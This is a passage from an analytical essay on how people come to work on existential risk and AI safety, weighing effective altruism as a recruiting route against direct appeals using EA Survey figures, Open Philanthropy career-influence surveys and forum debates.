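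Some of the preparation may even make people less likely to work on existential risk. The same critic noted that people on these programmes have stronger competing ethical demands on their careers than most people do. A student who has just learned how many animals suffer on factory farms has one more reason to turn down AI safety work. Training in evidence can have a similar effect, because someone who has learned to trust a charity on the basis of randomised trials has learned a standard that work on preventing extinction cannot meet. This was part of Thaya's difficulty at Microsoft.

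Preparation might also help people stay. Nick Laing, commenting on Zabel's post, predicted that people would agree with a bare warning about extinction and perhaps like it on Instagram, but that few of them would devote their lives to the problem. He thinks lasting movements, such as the civil rights movement and the major religions, rest on a worked-out philosophy. The psychology professor worried that constant attention to disaster can lead to burnout and fatalism among people who are already convinced, and suggested that a hopeful view of the future may protect them.

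Vanessa's commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe is one exception to Laing's prediction. Climate change may be a larger one. Thaya pointed out that scientists and activists persuaded governments to act on it without converting anyone to a new moral theory. Laing called his view a moderately thought-through "hot take". He suggested that somebody start a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists, and said he would love to be proved wrong.

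### What a fixed pitch would have missed

OllieBase, another commenter on Zabel's post, asked what would have happened if effective altruists had settled on a simpler pitch in the early 2010s. They would have told people that the best charities are extremely effective, that giving to them is an enormous opportunity to do good, and that this is reason enough to choose a path such as earning to give. They would have left out rigorous research, sensitivity to scale and expected value as needless complications. The movement might then have taken much longer to turn to existential risk.

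Like Nanda's real pitch, the imagined one presents a conclusion without the method that led people to it. Earning to give is a good example because 80,000 Hours later stopped recommending it to most people. Recruits who had learned only the conclusion might have kept taking jobs in finance.

The history of existential risk supports OllieBase's case less well. Arguments about the risk are older than effective altruism, so the movement's method did not discover the problem. At most, the method explains why people who had joined to fight poverty were willing to listen to those arguments.

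OllieBase offered all this as mild pushback, partly because people have a financial incentive not to disagree with someone who makes grants. That is a reason to discount some of the agreement under Zabel's post. But OllieBase also thought that priorities had not changed much lately, and found Zabel convincing on that point. Zabel responded similarly to the worry about uncertainty. She thought the arrival of powerful technology soon would probably continue to seem plausible enough to justify a strong focus on existential risk. She was predicting that the priority will not need correcting, but her reply doesn't explain who would notice if it did.

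Jelle Donders, also commenting on Zabel's post, argued that people who want to do the most good will take extinction seriously for as long as it is a top priority, while people who joined to prevent extinction have no similar reason to move on if something else becomes more important. Donders feared that a movement recruited to prevent extinction would compare causes less and become more dogmatic.

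MacAskill argued in his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that persuading people to adopt a means without the goal behind it can fail to advance that goal. People told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which spares cows but kills many more birds. Environmentalists who learned in the 1970s to oppose nuclear power kept opposing it, although he considers it one of the best clean technologies available. Similarly, if AI progress slowed for ten years and the danger receded, people who had joined because of the danger might leave for unrelated work, while longtermists would look for the next best way to improve the future.

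The fullest discussion took place in the comments on Nanda's post. One commenter objected that effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good, and that recruiters who present the answer lose the habit of comparing causes, which had led this commenter from development aid to climate change and then to AI. The commenter added that this approach may also attract people who care less about reasoning well, since an open question is part of what draws careful thinkers.

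Nanda answered by separating truth-seeking from cause neutrality, the willingness to work on whichever cause turns out to matter most. Recruiters can teach truth-seeking within a single field. A standard example in aid work is PlayPumps, roundabouts meant to pump water as children played on them, which often worked worse than ordinary hand pumps. Someone who has learned from that example to check whether a project works should notice if AI safety research is achieving nothing, even if they have never compared it with work on malaria. They might miss a more important cause, but Nanda did not expect to find one more than perhaps two to five times as important as AI or engineered disease. The commenter found this convincing and suggested that one organisation could look for new causes while most people worked directly on the known ones.

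That division of labour answers much of the objection, because only some people in a field need to keep comparing causes. But it works only if the others will listen to them. A researcher whose salary, friends and reputation depend on AI safety has a strong incentive not to conclude that it is useless. Effective altruism may help by making it respectable to change causes.

Yet openness to correction matters little if recruiters already know where they want people to end up, and Zabel was frank that she did. If organisers call a course a success when its graduates go into AI safety, the course is a direct appeal with a longer introduction. The movement's recent history doesn't settle whether it is open to correction. A contributor to *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (2024) wrote that longtermism already felt "very antiquated", because people had turned to the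 risk from AI within the next ten years. The contributor attributed this to the fraud at Bankman-Fried's exchange and to a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Members were still working on AI, but for a different main reason. Perhaps the conclusion that they should work on AI follows from several different premises, or perhaps they held the conclusion fixed and replaced the premises. A clearer sign of correction would be the movement talking its own recruits out of a field, as 80,000 Hours partly did with earning to give.

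### When goals come apart

Preventing extinction and doing the most good might one day require different things. Zabel gave the example of digital minds, computer systems that have experiences. She could imagine their welfare becoming more important, from an effective altruist's point of view, than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims coming into conflict. For instance, developers might make an AI system safer by confining it, watching it constantly and rewriting its goals. If the system could suffer, some of this might be cruel. A person who cares about all sentient beings would weigh that harm, while someone who only wants humanity to survive might not.

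Zabel accepted that recruits who share the movement's values are more helpful to it, other things being equal. She called the possible conflict something to watch for, but did not think it outweighed the case for more direct outreach. Her answer is reasonable as long as the conflict is hypothetical and direct outreach brings in many more people.

The disagreement over disasters that leave some survivors is more relevant to current work. Vanessa wrote that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction by her standards, since she and everyone she loves would still die. *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* argues that funders can support work on global catastrophic risks without accepting longtermism, but that longtermism affects how much of the money should go to existential risks in particular.

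Nanda guessed that, by a longtermist's standards, work against major disasters in general might be 3 to 30 times less efficient than work focused on the very worst ones. His critic used this estimate to argue that if a week of readings on longtermism has a decent chance of making someone's work ten times more valuable, the readings should stay in the course. At that ratio, a direct appeal that brings in 30 people to fight disasters in general would achieve as much as one that brings in three people to focus on extinction. Nanda still said that recruits who prevented the deaths of billions without affecting humanity's survival would be "a great outcome".

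But the calculation depends on longtermism, and many altruists are not longtermists. Someone who joined effective altruism to save children from malaria, and who counts only people now alive, would, like Vanessa, see little difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. People who care about distant strangers may also not care about digital minds, though an animal advocate might come to care about them more easily. MacAskill feared that humans might keep control of AI and then use it to lock in bad values permanently, a loss that people who came only to prevent extinction could overlook. Effective altruism exposes people to all these concerns, but someone who joins because of one need not share the others.

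Good motives also don't guarantee good conduct, as Bankman-Fried showed, and people with narrower motives may still treat everyone else well. Vanessa, for example, is committed to cooperating with others and wants social norms that reward people for improving the world, since such norms are in everyone's interest.

Motives probably matter most for the few people who decide what a field works on. The head of a research organisation, or a grantmaker choosing between bunkers and vaccines, has to decide which outcomes count and by how much. Recruiters could give more weight to values when they fill those posts and hire more widely for technical work, though today's engineers may run the organisations in ten years.

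## Do people who enter through effective altruism start out sceptical and change their minds?

Effective altruism's broad appeal helps existential-risk work only if enough of the people who join to help the poor or animals later switch to existential risk. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they had most prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Of the 784 who gave details of that cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change, the next most common.

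Rethink Priorities inferred which cause people had switched to, rather than asking them directly. It used a separate question that made everyone pick one broad cause from a short list: global poverty, animal welfare, the long-term future (which included existential risk), "meta" work such as building the movement, or something else. Of those who had changed cause, 53% picked the long-term future, though the survey's summary gives 54%. Among everyone who picked the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining. The figure was 65% for meta work and 16% for global poverty, so people often leave global poverty for other causes but seldom move to it.

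We can work out the overall share of respondents who changed cause and now favour the long-term future in two ways:

- 42% changed cause, and 53% of them picked the long-term future: 0.42 × 0.53 = 22%.
- 40.8% of respondents picked the long-term future, and 55% of them had changed cause: 0.408 × 0.55 = 22%.

The agreement shows that the published figures are consistent, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use the same people's answers.

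This 22% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who came to the long-term future from other causes. It would include someone who moved from nuclear war to AI, even though that person was working on existential risk all along. It may also include people who moved from poverty to climate change and never became concerned about extinction, since 46% of those who rated climate change a top priority picked the long-term future when they could choose only one broad cause.

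A rough estimate for poverty alone is lower. If people who had stopped prioritising poverty chose the long-term future at the same 53% rate as everyone else who had changed cause, then about 13% of respondents (0.42 × 0.57 × 0.53) had moved from poverty to the long-term future. When Rethink Priorities looked at narrower causes, it found that people who began with poverty had moved to many different ones. AI was their most common new priority, but well under half had chosen it.

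The same figures give a rough estimate of the share of people who joined for another cause and later moved to existential risk. About 18% of respondents picked the long-term future and had never changed cause. If everyone else began outside existential risk, then 22 of the other 82 in every 100 moved to it, or 27%. That is a sizeable share, but it describes only people who were still around to answer in 2019. And 45% of those who picked the long-term future had never changed cause, so they can't be counted as people whom the movement persuaded to leave another one.

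People's priorities also still varied with their starting points. Respondents who had come in through The Life You Can Save, a charity founded by Singer, were 16 percentage points more likely than others to pick global poverty, after adjusting for other differences. LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely to pick the long-term future. The model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices, so neither background determines what a person will prioritise.

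### The same people two years apart

The 2019 question relied on memory, and people who now worry about AI may misremember what they thought when they joined. Hurford and Barnett (2017) avoided this problem by matching 184 people's answers to the 2015 and 2017 EA Surveys and comparing how each person rated the causes in the two years.

| Change between 2015 and 2017 | AI | Global poverty |
|---|---|---|
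| Became a top or near-top priority | 36 people (20%) | 9 people (5%) |
| Stopped being a top or near-top priority | 7 people (4%) | 17 people (9%) |
| Became the top priority | 24 people (13%) | 11 people (6%) |
| Stopped being the top priority | 13 people (7%) | 35 people (19%) |

This is the best evidence that people already in the movement change their minds. About five people raised AI to a top or near-top priority for each one who lowered it. The shift was less one-sided at the very top, where 24 people promoted AI and 13 demoted it. Poverty remained the most popular cause overall, so many of those who came to take AI more seriously had not abandoned poverty.

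The comparison doesn't show how much effective altruism contributed to the change. Everyone who answered both surveys, two years apart, had stayed in the movement, and there was no comparison group of people outside it. If people who read about AI in the newspapers also became more worried over those two years, some of these 36 might have become more worried without effective altruism.

Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans, who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with later arrivals. In 2017 the veterans were much less likely to rate poverty highly as a cause, and about half rated AI highly. In the 2015 survey, however, the newcomers were less keen on poverty as a cause. Hurford and Barnett therefore thought that the veterans might have differed from later recruits from the start, rather than moving from poverty to AI over time. That fits the early movement's large LessWrong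 contingent.

### Former sceptics and people who had never heard the case

People can change cause without having been sceptical. Suppose three people joined effective altruism to fight malaria and now work on AI safety. Anna had never heard an argument about AI risk. Ben had heard several and thought them silly. Chloe had always accepted that AI was dangerous but thought malaria more urgent. All three would have given the same answer in 2019.

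The three cases have different implications for the choice of route. Anna might have responded just as well to a direct appeal, so her case shows only that effective altruism reached her first. Chloe already believed in the danger but needed a reason to rank it above malaria, and a movement that compares causes is well placed to give one. Only Ben is the former sceptic that defenders of the altruism-first route usually have in mind. *Survey-Proposal*, a plan on the EA Forum for a study of cause switching, noted that the 2020 EA Survey tracked people's preferences over time without examining why they changed. Without those reasons, a list of people's old and new causes can't show how many of them resemble Anna, Ben or Chloe.

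The case of Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell is the most similar to Ben's. He first heard about AI risk in 2007 from people who would later belong to the effective altruism community. Karnofsky (2016) described moving from sceptic to advocate in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Even at first, Karnofsky found the idea fascinating and thought it deserved more attention. He hesitated because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the concerns of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky had helped to found. He assumed that the experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them. He suspected one was that engineers could build powerful AI as a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves the decision to its user, rather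 than as an "agent", which acts on its own. That might remove much of the danger.

Many of the supporters he met also argued that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He rejected that argument, and in 2012 he published his objections to MIRI at length.

Karnofsky changed his mind between 2012 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco he met more people who worked on AI, and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the problem or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have a decisive rebuttal. He expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. Instead it attracted a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw nobody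 in the field use his tool argument. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Progress in machine learning also made him less hopeful that tools would be easier to build than agents. His opinion of effective altruists had improved too, so he was more inclined to believe they had thought their arguments through. He listed this as a secondary influence, after what he had learned about the experts.

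His story gives some support to each route. He had heard the case for AI risk directly but resisted it for years, and the argument from enormous stakes put him off. His work comparing good causes later gave him a reason to look again. He began to study MIRI more seriously in 2011, when GiveWell was considering how to assess projects without a proven record and more people were asking him about donating to MIRI. Someone without that work who dropped the question in 2007 might never have returned to it.

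Karnofsky's case is also unusual because he helped lead a funder that could investigate AI risk for years. Few newcomers can spend that long questioning AI researchers before they make up their minds. His change of mind contributed to the funder's decision to support the field, and one convert like him may matter more than a hundred others. He later joined Anthropic, and Wiblin reports that he now gives roughly even odds of things going well with AI even if humanity stays reckless. The obstacle he described has also shrunk as more researchers have voiced concern publicly, so today's sceptics may have different reasons for doubt.

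The commenter in the 2022 exchange who arrived through GiveWell and took several years to change their mind may be more typical. The Forum comment doesn't give enough detail to tell whether evidence, argument or long exposure persuaded them.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he was "a bit fuzzy" on what his own earlier views about AI had been, though he thought they were close to the community's. If even a specialist is unsure what he believed a few years ago, some people will answer wrongly when a survey asks what they believed the day they joined. Garfinkel was fairly confident that over the previous three years the community had become less gloomy and less inclined to expect very powerful AI soon, and he did not think new evidence could explain the whole shift. His account suggests that the community's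 opinions can move away from alarm as well as towards it.

### Does involvement persuade people, or select them?

The most consistent pattern in the EA Surveys is that more engaged people care more about existential risk. In 2019 they were also more likely to have changed cause. The survey's engagement scale ran from having merely heard of effective altruism to helping lead a group or working at an organisation close to the movement. Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes increased with engagement. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes such as AI risk and biosecurity, and 13% gave it only to causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

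The 2024 survey asked people to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that engagement predicted people's priorities far better than demographics did. Across all respondents, though, AI and global poverty were almost level at the top, with about 70% rating each a top or near-top priority.

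One explanation is that reading more and talking to colleagues persuades people that extinction is more important than they had thought. There is some support for this, as respondents in 2024 tended to agree that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities. The other explanation is selection. People who already care about existential risk may find more to do in the movement, while those who care about poverty may become less involved or leave.

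Selection can produce the whole pattern without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 300 people join because of existential risk and 700 because of poverty, and that nobody ever changes cause. Five years later they are distributed like this:

| Cause | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Global poverty | 140 | 280 | 280 |

Existential risk is now the priority of 56% of the highly engaged but only 18% of the less engaged. Among everyone still in the movement, the share who prioritise it has risen from 30% to 36%. A survey taken at that point would seem to show that involvement changes people's priorities, but the figures changed only because people with different priorities settled at different levels of engagement or left.

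Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, a set of technical notes on its surveys, makes a similar point with an invented trait, "jazziness". If jazzy people keep answering the survey only while they are heavily involved, and everyone else answers regardless, jazziness will look like a cause of involvement. To tell whether it is one, analysts need to know what people were like earlier and who has stopped answering.

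The way the surveys measure engagement may add to the problem, because someone who designs vaccination programmes for a government may be as committed as anyone but never apply to an effective altruist organisation or attend a conference. One commenter on the 2022 results thought the scale undercounts committed people in global health. Another noted that 80,000 Hours had strongly promoted AI safety careers and that AI safety jobs increasingly dominated its job board. A researcher at Rethink Priorities agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but said the pattern also appears with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, which began as a promise to help the global poor, leaned more towards longtermist causes than those who had not.

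Some people did change their minds, but selection may make their share look larger than it was. Selection cannot explain why some people rated AI higher in 2017 than they had in 2015, or account for everyone who remembers starting with a different cause. Highly engaged people also rose from 44% of survey respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022, but this does not fully explain the growth in support for longtermist causes, because support for work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear security rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

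### The people who left

How much larger depends on who leaves, and nobody knows this well. Using several years of EA Surveys, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 60% of people were still involved after four or five years. Matching email addresses gave only 16%, which is probably too low because people change addresses. Data from Giving What We Can suggested 74%, but Rethink Priorities thought this was probably too high because the estimate extended a single year's trend. It also warned that active members may not fill in the survey.

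Suppose 1,000 people join for poverty or animals and 200 of them later switch to existential risk. If 80% of those 200 stay in the movement, compared with 55% of the other 800, then 160 converts and 440 others remain. Overall retention is 60%, in line with the survey-based estimate. Converts make up 27% of those who remain, although only 20% of the original group changed their minds. The 27% in the 2019 data could therefore overstate the true rate by a third, even if everyone answered honestly.

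The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. A person might join through effective altruism, become convinced that AI is dangerous, take a job in AI safety and stop thinking of themselves as an effective altruist. The survey would miss them, though they are the kind of recruit the altruism-first route is supposed to produce.

People who feel at home in a movement are probably the most likely to stay. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed that 10% of highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated members drop out within five years, compared with 30% of members who call themselves engaged but are not socially integrated. *Retention in EA* compares his estimates with figures for vegetarians, civil rights activists and church youth programmes, and offers a guess that effective altruism keeps its most engaged members slightly better than other movements do. None of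 these figures separates people who came round to taking existential risk seriously from people who didn't.

*Empirical data on value drift* followed up 38 people whom its author had known as altruists five years earlier. Of the 16 who had been giving about half of their income, nine still were, and eight of the 22 who had been giving about a tenth still did. More than half had cut back, although many of those the author spoke to had once been confident they would stay altruistic. Moves between causes were not counted, so a donor who switched from AI safety to malaria nets but gave the same amount was recorded as unchanged. The figures show whether people kept giving, but not whether they changed their minds about extinction.

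### Following the crowd

Some people may switch causes because they think the community already has, as Nanda suspected of some longtermists. It is reasonable to trust people who have studied a question longer, as Karnofsky came to do. But if ten people move to AI safety because they trust the same friend, their decisions are not independent judgements that the arguments are good. They might also all move back if the friend changed her mind.

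A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that does AI alignment research, seemed to show that effective altruists misjudge what their community thinks. AE Studio recruited about 250 active effective altruists, mainly through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated how promising they found each cause, then predicted how the community would rate it. They expected AI and other existential risks to come top, but their own ratings put global health and animal welfare higher. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 25% agreed.

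A Rethink Priorities researcher disputed the result. AI risk and biosecurity came first in the organisation's own surveys, which included more than 500 people working for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 doing direct work. The researcher also objected to the word "promising", because someone can call every cause promising, or use the word for a young field with room to grow, without wanting it to receive the most resources. People might also put AI first themselves but dislike the movement's shift towards longtermism, or have no opinion on what others should do.

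AE Studio replied that it had deliberately sampled people who spent at least five hours a week on a particular cause, and that different questions should produce different answers. It also noted that Rethink Priorities had itself found complaints about the focus on AI and existential risk among members dissatisfied with the movement. The researcher accepted that a significant minority felt this way but thought "divided" described the community better than "lukewarm". AE Studio said its respondents' answers did not form two distinct groups, as they would in a divided community. But it said it would trust the Rethink Priorities results more as a guide to action, because the sample was larger and the questions were directly about resources.

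Rethink Priorities has the stronger evidence on how members rank causes. That weakens AE Studio's finding of a gap between what members believe and what they think others believe. AE Studio acknowledged that its participants' predictions were closer to the Rethink Priorities results than to their own answers, so the participants may have judged the community correctly but been an unusual sample of it. If so, the survey is not evidence that people defer to an imaginary consensus, though they may still defer to a real one. Neither organisation asked people why they held their priorities.

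### Accepting the cause without the philosophy

People can change cause without becoming longtermists. In the 2022 survey, 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause, though many of them rated another kind of cause just as highly. Only 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. If mostly the same people answered both questions, at least one in six respondents gave their highest rating to an existential risk or another longtermist cause without agreeing with that claim.

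The statement was strong, and people could reject it without being indifferent to future generations. In 2020, 68.5% had agreed with longtermism when asked a different question. Still, the 2022 answers fit Nanda's view that people can put these risks first without accepting longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, support for AI work rose while agreement with the longtermist statement fell very slightly.

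However, people who agreed with the statement were more likely to prioritise AI, while agreement was much less strongly related to support for biosecurity or nuclear security. Leaving longtermism out of an introduction may therefore matter little when the subject is pandemics and more when it is AI. But already being worried about AI may also make people more receptive to longtermism, and we can't tell from these correlations which belief came first.

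About 600 people answered a supplementary survey, run from December 2023 to January 2024, about how much the choice of causes had mattered when they joined. Asked to imagine that the movement had not been significantly involved in the causes that interested them most at the time, 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would still have become involved, and 31.5% leaned towards thinking they would not have. Most also said that the movement's general ideas had drawn them in more than its particular causes had.

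The general method may have been enough to attract the 57.2%. A broad movement would risk losing the 31.5% if it dropped the causes they came for. But the published totals don't show which causes those were, so the 31.5% could include people who joined because of AI and would probably have answered a direct appeal. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done in different circumstances, and all of them had joined.

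## Which routes did people now doing this work take?

Everyone who answers an EA Survey has some tie to effective altruism, but many do nothing about existential risk. To learn how people came to work on it, we have to ask those who do. Open Philanthropy did this in the autumn of 2020, when it surveyed 217 people who were doing longtermist work or considering it. Many of them worked, or planned to work, on AI risk, biosecurity, or building up effective altruism and its neighbouring communities. Zabel managed the project and Eli Rose carried it out. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose thought that most of the influences people described dated from 2015 to 2018, so the results mostly describe a period well before ChatGPT put AI in the news every day.

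Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to name people whose careers promised to do an unusual amount of good. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being permanently shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy asked the advisers to favour people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, because it wanted to know what recent recruiting had achieved. It invited 242 people to complete a form for $200, which Rose guessed took about three hours, and 217 did so.

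With a response rate of 90%, the few who didn't answer can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Advisers could name only people they had heard of, and some worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Invitees also had to know effective altruism and related ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, not to find the questions strange. A virologist who took up pandemic preparedness after working on an outbreak, and who had never met an effective altruist, would probably not have been invited. So the survey shows how people within reach of one funder's network entered the field, but not what share of the whole field came through effective altruism.

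Open Philanthropy found that its respondents were far more engaged in effective altruism than people who took that year's EA Survey. Forty-four percent had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% of those who took the 2019 EA Survey.

### First contact

Respondents wrote a paragraph or two about how they had come to longtermist work, and then described how they first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". Open Philanthropy used that phrase to include the rationalists' ideas, Bostrom's arguments about existential risk, and occasionally futurist writing such as Ray Kurzweil's. Ideas of this kind could therefore first reach someone on the altruism-first route, through Singer's TED talk, or on the direct route, through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

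Rose read each answer and tagged it with the source of the first contact. About 15% of people got more than one tag, because they couldn't remember which source came first or had met several at about the same time. The tagging took some judgement. For example, if a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published free online, and the person read all of it and ended up spending their evenings on LessWrong, Rose would credit the novel rather than the friend. He credited Singer only when the work mentioned effective altruism. If someone read *Animal Liberation* as a teenager and found effective altruism years later by another path, he did not credit Singer. That rule probably leads to an undercount of people who had read altruistic writing before they first heard about extinction.

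Personal contacts were the most common source of first exposure. A friend, partner, relative or other contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%) and a central part in about 26%. No single introducer was named more than twice. The median respondent was 20 years old at first exposure, and the median year was 2015.

The tag for a friend doesn't show which route someone took, because the friend might have talked about malaria or about AI. Some of the written sources are just as hard to place. Several people began with the blog Wait But Why, which had published a long piece on superintelligence, based on Bostrom and Kurzweil, and another on choosing a career, which linked to 80,000 Hours. Readers who started with the superintelligence piece took the direct route, while those who started with the career piece took the altruism-first route.

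Thirteen people (6%) described coming across two groups of ideas independently. Someone might, for example, have found LessWrong and GiveWell separately and only later learned that they were connected. Rose thought the true number was much higher, because the survey had not asked about it. It is hard to credit either route alone for recruiting these people. If either introduction would have been enough, closing one route would not have kept them out, but if they needed both, closing either one would have.

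Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* allows a comparison with the wider movement, though it covered only where people had first heard of effective altruism. Of the 1,912 people who answered, 16% named a personal contact, 13% named 80,000 Hours and 9% named a book, article or blog post. A respondent who read Bostrom at 17 and first heard of effective altruism from a friend at 20 would count under personal contact. The earlier reading would be credited in Open Philanthropy's survey but not in this one.

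Even so, the two sets of answers look broadly alike. Personal contact was the most common route in both, by a wider margin among Open Philanthropy's respondents. Somewhat more of those respondents had come from LessWrong and from Yudkowsky's novel, which is weak evidence that the rationalist route brought in a larger share of the people doing the work than of the movement's members. Fewer had come from podcasts, about 2% compared with 7%, mostly because podcasts, above all Sam Harris's, brought in many people during 2020, and Open Philanthropy's advisers seldom knew anyone so new.

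How people reach a survey also affects its results. A quarter of EA Survey respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%. The true figure probably lies between the two. People whom 80,000 Hours introduced to the movement are also the most likely to follow its links, so excluding everyone who did so undercounts them.

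By the *EA Survey 2022*, the share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through personal contact had risen to 22.6%, and to 30.2% among women and non-binary respondents. Hearing of it first through 80,000 Hours had also become more common, while LessWrong and GiveWell, the sources most clearly tied to a single route, had become less common.

### What they gave the credit to

A first introduction may matter less than what later turned an interest into a job. Open Philanthropy therefore asked people what had most increased the good they expected to do. Respondents first named up to four factors of any kind, without a list to choose from. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, writers, groups and forums, and picked the three that had helped them most. Each item gained one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", and lost the same number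 for the equivalent hindering ratings.

Seven influences did well however Rose counted:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which earned most of its points through the conferences it runs
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the works of Nick Bostrom
- the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky
- the works of Peter Singer

OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures and worse on others.

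Both routes therefore appear at the top, effective altruism through Singer and direct appeal through Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The institutions are harder to assign to one route. 80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, but a visitor to its website could have read about AI risk within minutes. No single influence received more than 10% of the points. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few recruiting efforts would be more than a hundred times as important as the rest, but the best-performing of the 34 items scored about 40 times as much as the worst.

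Organisations received 60–70% of the credit among the listed items. Books, blogs and other written work received 20–30%, and groups and discussion forums 10–20%. On the only measure where people could also credit individuals they had dealt with in person, organisations received roughly 40%, individuals 30%, written work 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

These proportions matter for the argument about pitches because Thaya, Nanda and Zabel were mostly debating which message to open with, while members of their field gave most of the credit to organisations and people. Around 2017, a student persuaded by Singer could go on to a local group, a conference and a career adviser. A student persuaded only that AI might kill everyone would have found less support of this kind, and might well have ended up at the same effective altruism group. A direct message with few organisations behind it would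 therefore do badly in this survey even if it were more convincing than the effective altruism one.

University groups received 65–75% of all the credit that went to groups, and four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 40–55% by themselves. Some of this may reflect which students the advisers knew. Relative to its size, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced about twice as many respondents from its undergraduates as Oxford or Cambridge did, yet Rose picked it out as a place where a group could probably have achieved much more. Many MIT students therefore seem to have entered the field without much help from a campus group. Some members of the successful groups might have done the same, so the groups may not be responsible for all the careers that people credited to them.

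People are also unreliable judges of what changed their lives. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and their answers were not anonymous to the people running it. Local groups ranked higher without a list (first or joint first) than with one (fourth or seventh). Rose checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one organisation, work or forum among the most important factors in their lives, then chosen another over it from the list. He recommended giving the two ways of asking about equal weight and treating all the results with some suspicion.

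When people weren't given a list to choose from, about half of the factors they named had no clear link to effective altruism or related ideas. Examples were a supportive family and having always been altruistic. Recruiters can't provide these, but they can look for people who already have them.

The survey also gives a little evidence on whether one route brings in better-suited people. Advisers gave each respondent a confidential number for how much good they expected that person's career to do, and Rose ran the analysis with and without these weights. Influences that had helped many people had generally helped the most promising people too. OpenAI was the clearest exception. It did much better with the weights because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Rose reported no notable lead for either Singer's side of the list or Bostrom's. But the weights were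 quick guesses by people close to the funder, and they tended to favour respondents who had been involved longer.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents how to recruit more people very similar to themselves, and the 126 who answered gave widely varying advice. Since even people so closely matched in education and outlook disagreed about what would attract others like them, one message is unlikely to suit everybody.

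### What has changed since

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, one of its grantmakers, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Her team supports many of the programmes in question. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They named the four most important influences on their career paths without choosing from a list.

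| Influence | People who put it in their top four | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

Effective altruism's institutions still dominate, and Yudkowsky leads the other writers by a wide margin. The largest entry, university groups, is ambiguous because the table puts all such groups together, and students had by then begun to form separate AI safety groups. Bergal warned that the funder had found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and that people may have named programmes because they knew who paid for them. The answers mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022.

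Bergal gives her impression of the years since. She thinks that before 2023, many more of the people now doing important AI safety work came in through effective altruism than through AI safety directly, and that it has since become more common for people to encounter AI safety directly. She is well placed to notice, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into this kind of work. But she gives no figures for either period, and those who encounter AI safety directly could still be a minority.

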